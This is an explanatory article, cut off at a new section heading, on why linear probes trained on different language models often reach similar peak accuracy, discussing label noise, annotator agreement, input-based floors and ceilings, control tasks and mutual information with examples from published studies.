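# Why linear probes on different language models reach similar peak accuracy, and what small annotated samples can show

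## Linear probes, peak accuracy and the pattern to be explained

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries information about a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a statement is true. Probes are a standard tool for studying large language models because they take little compute and reduce a hard question to one score. Researchers who probe several models on the same data often get nearly equal scores, even when the models differ severalfold in size and come from different developers. The models may represent the property equally well, but nearly equal scores can also arise in at least two other ways.

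### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adds to it, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. In the version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each token has 3,584 activations after each layer.

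The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations and compared these classifiers to thermometers, because they measure a network at many points without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image model, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea itself to slightly earlier studies of word vectors, from 2015.

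For a language model and a property with two values, the usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay fixed, and nothing the probe learns flows back into them.
2. Run every labelled example through the model and keep one vector per example at a given layer. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, take the vector at the last token of the prompt and standardise each of its numbers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, averages over all the tokens instead.
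3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector.
4. Score the fitted probe on examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat at the other layers, or at a selection of them, and report the best score. This is the model's peak accuracy.

Step 3 has an exact form. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ assigns example $i$, with vector $h_i$, the probability $p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$ of a positive label, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

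$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first part grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The second, the L2 penalty, grows with the size of the weights, and researchers set its strength $\alpha$ on a separate set of examples. The penalty matters because a probe on 3,584 numbers, fitted to a few hundred labels, can nearly always reproduce its training labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled. The training score therefore means very little, and only the held-out score counts. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

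Researchers report accuracy at the best layer rather than the last because the last layer of a language model often gives lower accuracy. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes to tell which of two responses people preferred, and in a small Qwen 3 model accuracy peaked around layer 15 of 28. The peak depends on which layers researchers try and how they choose among them.

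Two scores are in common use. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on how common each label is: if 90% of the examples are negative, a classifier that always answers "negative" scores 90%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

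$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-}).$$

Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix of labels. AUROC and accuracy can differ. For example, a probe that gives every positive example a probability of 0.4 and every negative one 0.3 has an AUROC of 1, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it classifies every example as negative. Wu and Wei report probe error, which is one minus AUROC, because it makes differences near the top of the scale easier to see.

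### Models that tie, and models that don't

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed Pythia, a family of open models available in many sizes, with saved copies from throughout training. Each prompt listed six pairs of an entity and a task, followed by distracting text and then a question about one of the entities. They tested whether a probe could recover that entity's task from the model's activations at the end of the question. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt gives an accuracy of 1/6, about 0.17.

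At the end of training, the probes on the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar accuracies, between 0.65 and 0.71. (The authors excluded the 2.8-billion model because some of its saved copies had duplicate weights.) The probes on the two smaller models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, ended at or barely above the guessing level. Accuracy therefore rose sharply between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but changed little with the nearly sevenfold increase from 1 billion to 6.9 billion.

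The three models tied under one particular procedure, in which every probe used a fixed middle layer, so 0.65–0.71 is not strictly a peak over layers. A second implementation by the same authors, which shared no analysis code with the first and chose its layer on separate data, reached 0.972 on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The layer may not be the only thing that changed, since the second implementation used its own paired trials. Still, this result makes it hard to believe that 0.71 is the most a task of this kind allows, or the most a probe can get out of that model.

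The same paper also reports results for OLMo-2, another open family. The probes ended at 2.33 times the guessing level for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.20 times for the 7-billion model and 1.58 times for the 13-billion model. These scores differ considerably and do not rise steadily with model size. They are weak evidence, though, because the 7-billion series stops early in training and the authors did not release the code for these probes, so nobody can check how they chose the layer.

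Galatolo and Beloucif's preference probes are a cleaner example of the pattern, covering three models from three developers and three datasets of human or AI preferences. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the models before any preference training.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 | 62.1 | 75.3 |

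On each dataset, the models' scores differ by less than 4 points, although the largest model has more than six times as many parameters as the smallest. A single model's scores differ by up to 20 points across datasets, so the dataset predicts the score far better than the model does. The reported uncertainties run from 1.6 to 4.0 points, about as large as the gaps between models, so the results are compatible with either no difference between models or a modest one.

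Probes on different models do not always reach similar accuracy, however. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. The share of datasets on which the probe succeeded rose with model size, from 13.4% to 94.0%. A probe succeeded if it clearly beat one fitted to shuffled labels, by a margin of at least 5%. This threshold can exaggerate differences between models, since two with almost the same accuracy may fall on either side of it, but it is unlikely to produce such a wide range by itself. Wu and Wei, who had up to a million training labels per task, found that probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family. An explanation therefore has to cover why models reach similar accuracy on some datasets and under some procedures but differ on others.

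### What a peak score is made of

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be answered without points of comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two. The floor is what simple features of the input, such as word counts, already predict. The ceiling is the best prediction that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg works with numerical targets and the share of variance explained, but the reasoning also applies to accuracy. A model computes its activations from the input, so no classifier that sees only the activations can beat the best classifier that sees the whole input.

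Call the accuracy of that best classifier $A^{*}$. The peak score then breaks down as

$$\text{peak}=A^{*}-L_{\text{rep}}-L_{\text{lin}}-L_{\text{train}}+e+g .$$

The three losses refer to the model's best layer, meaning the layer whose fitted probe would score highest on an unlimited supply of new examples. None of the losses can be negative.

$L_{\text{rep}}$ is the drop in accuracy from the best classifier on the input to the best classifier of any kind on the activations. $L_{\text{lin}}$ is the further drop when the classifier has to be linear. The two can move in opposite directions. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. Similarly, later layers of a network never add information about the input, but they can make it much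 easier for a linear classifier to use. The linearly accessible information is the accuracy left after both losses, which is the accuracy of the best linear classifier given unlimited training labels.

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy lost by having too few training labels to find that classifier. A small part of this loss may remain even with unlimited labels, because logistic regression minimises the loss written out above, not the number of mistakes. The term $e$ is the chance variation from the choice of test examples, which can be positive or negative and averages zero. The term $g$ is the gain from reporting whichever layer scored highest on the test examples. It is never negative and is often small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), with twelve layers to choose from, it averaged between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task.

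The losses adapt a scheme that Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) built for image models in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*. They consider a probe under progressively worse conditions and take the differences in error between successive steps, so the terms add up by construction. Their main analysis leaves out the error that no classifier could avoid, because it doesn't depend on the model's design. That is a reason to keep it here, since a term that is the same for every model is an obvious candidate for explaining why models reach similar accuracy.

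Models also tie if $L_{\text{rep}}$ and $L_{\text{lin}}$ add up to the same amount in each of them, and the shared score can then lie well below $A^{*}$. Or the losses may differ between models and cancel out, as they did for two of the 169 image models studied by Dubois and colleagues. With the full set of training labels, probes on these two models nearly tied, at 76% and 74%. With three labelled images per class, they reached 37% and 63%. The first model had more linearly accessible information, but probes on the second needed far fewer labels to extract what was there. The test-sample term $e$ can also close a real gap by chance. The layer term $g$ shifts every model's score in the same direction, so it will seldom create a tie, though it can reorder models that are a point apart.

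### An invented example

In an invented example, a team has 600 annotated sentences. For each of three models, A, B and C, it trains probes on 480 sentences and tests them on the other 120. The probes at the models' best layers get 101, 103 and 104 test sentences right, respectively, for accuracies of 84.2%, 85.8% and 86.7%. The best and worst models differ by three sentences.

There are three possible explanations. The first is that no probe can score higher on this dataset, because some labels are wrong or can't be determined from the sentences. The second is that the models make the same information equally accessible to a linear probe. The third is that the models do differ but the annotated sample is too small to show it, either because 480 training labels are too few for a probe to exploit the better model's advantage or because 120 test labels are too few to detect it.

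All three explanations fit the scores. The table shows one set of invented values for each, in percentage points, and uses the training-label form of the third.

| | Dataset sets the ceiling | Same accessible information | Too few training labels (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction from the input | 87 | 97 | 97, 97, 97 |
| Lost in the representation or missed by a linear readout | 1 | 10 | 7, 4, 1 |
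| Lost to few training labels | 1 | 2 | 5, 8, 11 |
| Accuracy on endless new sentences | 85 | 85 | 85, 85, 85 |

In every column, luck in the test sample and the choice of layer account for the remaining −0.8, +0.8 and +1.7 points. The test-label form of the third explanation works just as well. If the probes' accuracies on an unlimited supply of new sentences were 82%, 86% and 90%, the team should expect about 98, 103 and 108 correct answers, but getting 101, 103 and 104 would not be unusual.

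The team could tell some of these cases apart with more training labels. With unlimited labels, the probes in the first column would rise to 86%, those in the second to 87%, and those in the third to 90%, 93% and 96%. The first two columns would still be very hard to distinguish, so the team would need different evidence to separate them, such as a classifier with access to the whole sentence that scores well above 87% on the same labels.

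## The view that the dataset sets the ceiling

The language models differ in size, developer and weights, but the probes all use the same texts and labels. If the probes all peak at a similar accuracy, the dataset is an obvious place to look for the cause.

Galatolo and Beloucif's preference probes fit this view well, because their scores depended far more on the dataset than on the model. Training the models on preferences also changed accuracy by less than 3 points in most cases. On HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between chatbot replies, all six scores from before and after training were between 57.7% and 61.5%. On Nectar, a fourth model, Llama 2, peaked at 78.3%, within the range of the other three. Llama 2 can't have memorised Nectar's labels, because Meta released the model four months before Nectar appeared.

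### Wrong labels lower the ceiling and narrow the gaps

Suppose a probe predicts the correct label of a test example with probability $a$, and annotation errors flip each test label with probability $r$, independently of everything else. The probe then matches the recorded label in two cases: when both are right and when both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)r=r+a(1-2r).$$

A perfect probe scores $1-r$, which is the ceiling, and label errors multiply the gap between any two probes by $1-2r$. With 12% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 become measured accuracies of 0.842 and 0.804, so a gap of 5 points becomes 3.8. If the two classes are equally common, AUROC follows the same formula, with the true AUROC in place of $a$.

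Noise of this kind can hide most of the gap between two models only if it also keeps both scores low. To shrink a 5-point gap to 1 point, 40% of the labels would have to be wrong, and then no probe could score above 60%, sampling error aside. An observed accuracy of $s$ implies that $r$ is at most $1-s$, so at least a share $2s-1$ of any true gap remains. If two models tie at 85%, that share is at least 70%, so label noise can explain the tie only if the true accuracies were already close, for example because both models are nearly perfect. At 60%, as little as a fifth of the gap may remain, and noise is a much better explanation.

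The formula assumes that the errors have no pattern, but annotators may, for instance, favour the longer of two answers whatever its quality. A probe can learn such a habit, reproduce the annotators' mistakes and score above $1-r$. Random errors in the training labels leave the best classifier unchanged if they affect both classes at the same rate, below one half, though the probe needs more examples to find it.

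### What agreement between annotators implies

Researchers rarely know $r$. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers can observe how often two annotators match each other, but not how often annotators match the true label. The rate at which two annotators agree, $A$, puts limits on the ceiling, but in general it is not the highest score a classifier could reach, though people often treat it that way.

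Take a task with two possible labels and exchangeable annotators, meaning that they all come from the same pool and label each example independently. For a given example, let $m$ be the share of the pool that would give the more popular label. Two annotators agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. The best possible classifier always gives the popular label, so it matches a test label from one random annotator with probability $m$. Writing $d=2m-1$ for the majority's lead and averaging over examples gives

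$$A=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2},\qquad \text{ceiling}=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d]}{2}.$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, and the ceiling is at least $A$. Since the average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, there is also an upper limit:

$$A\;\le\;\text{ceiling}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals $A$ when annotators are unanimous on some examples and evenly split on all the others. It reaches the upper limit when annotators disagree at the same rate on every example. The best classifier can beat the agreement rate because it always predicts the majority label, while two annotators disagree whenever only one of them departs from it.

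Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled examples at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number, and a logistic regression learned from 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an F1 score of 0.58, while the model agreed with them at 0.67. F1 combines two kinds of error, and in this symmetric set-up it equals accuracy on average. The formula allows a ceiling between 58% and 70% when agreement is 58%. In later simulations, the model lost its advantage when the annotators relied heavily on a second number that was not given to the model. Richie and colleagues also point to 20 real systems, from six papers, that beat the agreement between annotators.

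### HH-RLHF and the 63% figure

Galatolo and Beloucif treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling on probe accuracy. They report that their HH-RLHF probes plateau at about 60–62%, cite annotator agreement of about 63%, and conclude that the probes are approaching the noise limit of the labels rather than a limit of the models. The two figures are comparable in that both refer to choices between two responses. But if annotators are exchangeable and agree 63% of the time, the ceiling could be anywhere from 63% to 75.5%.

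The probes' scores imply very different levels of performance at the two ends of that range. At 63%, annotators would be unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Probes that score 57.7% to 61.5% overall would then be right on about 80% to 94% of the unanimous pairs, which is close to the limit. At 75.5%, annotators would split roughly three to one on every pair. The same probes would pick the majority's choice only 65% to 73% of the time, and noise would have halved the measured gap between the best and worst probes.

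Having ten annotators label each pair could distinguish these cases. They would all agree on about 26% of pairs in the first case and 6% in the second. Adding only a third annotator would not help, because for two-way preferences the rate at which two people agree determines the rate at which three do.

A more basic problem is that the 63% measures how often Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the data, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the dataset, reports the figure from about 320 test examples. Researchers and crowdworkers are not interchangeable, and the test labels come only from the crowdworkers.

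The lower limit still holds after this change, because a researcher's judgement is one way of predicting a crowdworker's label from the text. It is right 63% of the time, so the best classifier must do at least as well. But 63% is no longer an upper limit. If the crowdworkers all applied one consistent standard and the researchers applied another, the two groups might agree on only 63% of pairs while a classifier could predict the crowdworkers' labels almost perfectly. The figure also has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, because it comes from only 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their classifier did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

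That classifier is the best evidence on the question. It was a preference model with 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic fine-tuned on most of about 140,000 comparisons to predict the crowdworkers' choices. On the 320 examples, its predictions matched the crowdworkers' choices more often than the researchers' judgments did, and its accuracy was higher still on the full test set. So the ceiling on HH-RLHF is some way above 63%, and the probes, which reached at most 61.5%, are below it. The probes had only 500 training labels and used much smaller models, and either could explain the gap.

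The make-up of the dataset may also have limited the probes' accuracy. HH-RLHF combines choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one, and Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one of these did much worse than chance on the other. If the probes' sample contained both, a single linear direction had to fit two partly opposed standards.

Two other papers report agreement among the annotators themselves. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed less often than those who judged helpfulness and safety separately, so some of the disagreement came from the question they were asked and not from careless work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement within two groups, the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data and a separate group who did not. The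 last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above.

| Annotators and task | Agreement (%) | Possible ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7 | 61.7–74.1 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5 | 66.5–78.7 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0 | 69.0–80.8 |
| OpenAI, training labellers | 72.6 | 72.6–83.6 |
| OpenAI, separate labellers | 77.3 | 77.3–86.9 |

The ranges are 9 to 12 points wide, so even a proper agreement rate seldom shows whether a probe has reached its limit.

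### UltraFeedback and Nectar

A more direct test is to look for another method that beats the shared score on the same task. If one does, the dataset wasn't the limit. Galatolo and Beloucif ran two other methods, though their purpose was to compare ways of labelling data. In one, an instruction-tuned model read both responses and chose between them. In the other, they fine-tuned the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, as a classifier on the same 500 labels as the probe. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

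| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, three models | 57.7–61.5 | 60.2–62.6 | 75.3–79.0 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Qwen 3 0.6B | 56.5 | 57.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B as judge | 47.2 | 71.2 | 89.9 |

On Nectar, the probes' shared score is not the dataset's ceiling. A larger model, used as a judge, reached almost 90% by reading the text, and fine-tuning the smallest model with no additional labels raised its accuracy 10 points above that of its own probe. On UltraFeedback, the judge beat every probe by more than 8 points. HH-RLHF was the only dataset where neither method improved on the probes. The judge did no better than guessing there, but probes on far smaller models beat it by at least 10 points, so its score is a poor guide to how well the labels can be predicted from the text.

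The dataset still determines how hard the task is for every method, which is enough to explain why scores vary much more across datasets than across models. But a task can be equally hard for three models even if none of them has reached the dataset's ceiling.

### How much the input allows

Correct labels can also limit a comparison. The text may contain too little to determine them, or it may give them away so openly that every model succeeds. The floor and ceiling that Garg proposes put both cases on one scale. For a numerical target $T$, simple features $O$ and the whole input $I$, their exact forms are

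$$\text{floor}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \text{ceiling}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

A normalised score then gives the part of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

$U$ is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling, and negative for a probe that does worse than the simple features.

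Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose the target $T$ depends on the simple features $O$ and on a hidden quantity $Z$, which a model has to infer from the rest of the input. Under weak target sensitivity, the target barely depends on $Z$, so the simple features predict it almost as well as the whole input does, and the floor is close to the ceiling. If a unit change in $Z$ moves the target by at most $L$, the headroom is at most $\mathbb{E}[L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]/\mathrm{Var}(T)$. Under weak identification, the input contains little information about $Z$, so the ceiling is close to the floor even if the target depends strongly on $Z$. The headroom is then at most $M^2 J/(2\,\mathrm{Var}(T))$, where $M$ is the most that $Z$ can move the target and $J$ is the information, in nats, that the rest of the input carries about $Z$ once the simple features are fixed.

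Two probes that at least match the floor can differ by no more than the headroom between the floor and the ceiling. When that headroom is small, their scores will be close, however much the models differ.

To test the scheme, Garg trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies' estimates of the same effect. The input gave each study's estimate and sampling variance, but not how much the true effect varied between studies. The model had to infer that from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variation, and the simple features were the sampling variances alone. Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly, having generated the data. Garg then applied the trained models to new data in which sampling error was the larger source of uncertainty.

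| Largest model | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score ($R^2$) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalised score $U$ | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the ceiling had dropped, mostly through weak identification. The probe still recovered about the same share of what was left, so the representation had not broken down, even though the models' own prediction error rose at least twelvefold. These probes could be nonlinear, but in a variant that used only linear probes and also gave them the sampling variances, the share was 95% on both sets of data.

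Real data can mislead in the same way. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on single-cell measurements of gene activity, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity really varies from cell to cell. The simple features were the sequencing depths, which measure how thoroughly each cell was read. The probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60 on one dataset, and 0.57 against a floor of 0.13 on another. The recovered shares were nearly the same, at 57% and 52%.

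$U$ is less useful for comparing two models on a single dataset. Both models have the same floor and ceiling, so equal scores always give equal values of $U$. In that case, the gap between the floor and the ceiling still shows how much the models' scores could have differed.

### Published probes against the text alone

Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of language models, using only counts of short character or word sequences in the input. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents where places are and when people lived or when works appeared. In the table, the floor is the score achieved by predicting from the spelling of the name or headline alone, and all scores are shares of variance explained.

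| Target | Floor | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | $U$ (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

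For world places, the two models score nearly the same despite a tenfold difference in size, and both score far higher than predictions from spelling alone. For New York City, neither model clearly beats predictions from the spelling of the name, which often includes a borough or a street number. The larger model's better score there may only mean that it uses such cues better. The headlines show that the same two models can differ by 19 points when the dataset allows it.

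Results for truth probes depend on the test. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, the wording of a statement predicts its truth no better than guessing, but on two datasets of number comparisons it predicts truth with 97% and 99% accuracy, because the number words reveal the answer. Probes trained and tested on those two datasets could hardly differ. Training on the number comparisons and testing on Spanish–English translations lowers the accuracy of predictions from wording to 49%, yet the published probes on Llama 2 13B and 70B both reach 97%. Surface cues can't explain that tie, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for either model to do better. On harder transfers, the scores differ widely. With probes trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations,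 the smaller model scores 75% and the larger 37%. With probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", they score 7% and 55%.

Probes for user attributes have the least room to improve. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations, and all of Chen's published scores lie within the classifier's margin of error. The user's side of the conversation was enough to get these results. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and part of what the classifier picked up was the writing model's style. When a classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Since the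 text classifier leaves only 2 to 8 points to gain, almost any competent models would tie on this dataset. Word counts also separate the classes in a test set for evaluation awareness (whether a model registers that it is being tested), and on some publicly available safety datasets, 32 labels are enough for a probe to reach its peak accuracy.

There are two objections to this use of floors and ceilings. First, Garg set the ceilings for these probes to 1 without estimating them. That is exact for the board game Othello, another of the re-read cases, because the moves determine the board. Elsewhere it assumes that the dataset does not limit the score, which is the question at issue. If the true ceiling is lower, $U$ is too low. For example, if the true ceiling for world places were 0.93, the two Llama models would have recovered 84% and 94% of the headroom, and their near-tie would look like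 the result of both approaching the ceiling. Second, a weak text classifier makes the floor too low and $U$ too high. Garg therefore treats these values as approximate.

The other objection is that a floor equal to the probe's score does not show that the model lacks the information. If a user mentions homework and a maths teacher, word counts can predict the user's age group, but a language model may also represent it. Garg accepts this, and concludes only that we cannot tell from the published accuracies whether the model represents its user. The floor still explains why models tie, because if word counts alone reach 97%, any model that keeps the words linearly accessible will match that score, whether or not it represents education itself.

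### Control tasks and other baselines

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) contains an earlier baseline related to Garg's floor. Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading it off the representation. For the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, they built a control task in which they gave each distinct word a random label from the same set and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

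On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did nearly the same on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also mislead. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

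*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that the representation can't help with random labels. Its method, which reads out the property by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task of the same kind. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that preserves word identity makes random labels per word easy to learn. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe, which makes selectivity a doubtful basis for ranking models that store word identity differently.

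Later versions adapt the control to the shortcut available in the dataset. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an intervention that copies a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Copying states from earlier in the reasoning succeeds more often, so position alone helps predict success. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so the probe can use only position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The two models' results are still close after this subtraction, so position was not the only source of their similarity.

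A second model can also serve as the baseline. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests with a mildly unkind or otherwise awkward premise, and it answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. A linear probe on its activations just before the response predicted which ones with an accuracy of 0.87 (averaged over the two classes). The same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which had written none of the responses, reached 0.72, because ambiguous requests tend to lead to questions and a small model's activations also reflect the ambiguity. Most of the larger model's above-chance probe accuracy was therefore available from the prompts alone. The rest may come from something specific to the larger model, or that model may just represent the same prompts in more detail.

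### A tie that disappears on new corpora

Mixed datasets can supply cues that a simple baseline misses. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, for language learners' proficiency. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. In one test they mixed all the collections and held out a fifth of the essays, and in the other they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth. The table gives the best layer's score in quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

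| Model | Linear regression, mixed | Neural-network classifier, mixed | Linear regression, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.682 | 0.704 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.672 | 0.734 | 0.404 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.377 |
| Gemma 0.3B | 0.659 | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| E5-Large 0.6B | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.520 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 0.624 | 0.635 | 0.418 |
| Llama-Embed 8B | 0.602 | 0.677 | 0.367 |
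| Length features only | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On mixed collections, linear probes on the three Qwen models score within 0.01 of each other, although the largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. A neural network given the same activations reached 0.740, so the essays did not limit the linear probes to that score. On a new collection, the linear scores fall sharply and the three Qwen models separate, with the smallest scoring highest. The spread across all seven models nearly doubles, from 0.080 to 0.153. The new order is not very reliable, because scores on new collections varied erratically from layer to layer. Part of the fall, which also occurred in the baseline, is due to the metric, because a single collection usually covers a narrower range of levels than the mixture, and this makes a high kappa harder to reach.

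Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the collections, such as language and topic, more than proficiency. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 belong to just two levels, and one of the English collections has a single essay below the intermediate level. A probe can therefore predict level better if its model distinguishes Italian from English, as all seven presumably do. The baseline used only essay, sentence and word length, so it lacked this cue and its score was too low a point of comparison. Adding each essay's language and collection to the baseline would show how much of the shared 0.68 came from the way the data were assembled.

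## The view that the models hold the same linearly accessible information

Probes on the three Qwen models could reach similar peak accuracy by using cues from how the essay collections were put together, but only because a linear classifier can read those cues from each model. According to the second explanation, the probes tie because the models share this kind of linearly accessible information.

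### Why mutual information can't explain the pattern

It would be natural to say that the models contain the same amount of information about the label. In the standard sense of "information" this is nearly always true, so it explains very little. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label $Y$ disappear once the representation $R$ is known:

$$I(Y;R)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R).$$

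Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The data-processing inequality, $I(Y;R)\le I(Y;S)$, means that the activations $R$ can't contain more information about the label $Y$ than the input sentence $S$ does.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two sides are in theory equal for BERT, an early language model. The paper assumes that the model never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors. This is a mild assumption if one ignores rounding, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The sentence can then in principle be reconstructed from its vectors, so the inequality also holds in the other direction. The argument doesn't rely on anything specific to BERT, so it applies to other language models too.

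A perfect probe would therefore reach the dataset's ceiling $A^{*}$ on every model, and the loss $L_{\text{rep}}$ would be zero for all of them. Real probes reach different accuracies on different models, so the differences must come from how easily a probe can extract the information. A tie between two linear probes must also come from something more specific than the total amount of information.

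Pimentel and colleagues instead advised researchers to use the most powerful probe they can train, because any probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. Their own results show that even powerful probes can miss information. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's vectors and from fastText, a set of word vectors that take no account of context. Both sets of vectors determine the word, so in theory BERT's can't do worse. In Turkish, however, BERT's vectors left 0.36 of 3.03 bits of uncertainty and fastText's left 0.23, because the networks had too little training data to recover all the information in BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research on probes should turn to "ease of extraction", which they did not try to define.

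### Usable information

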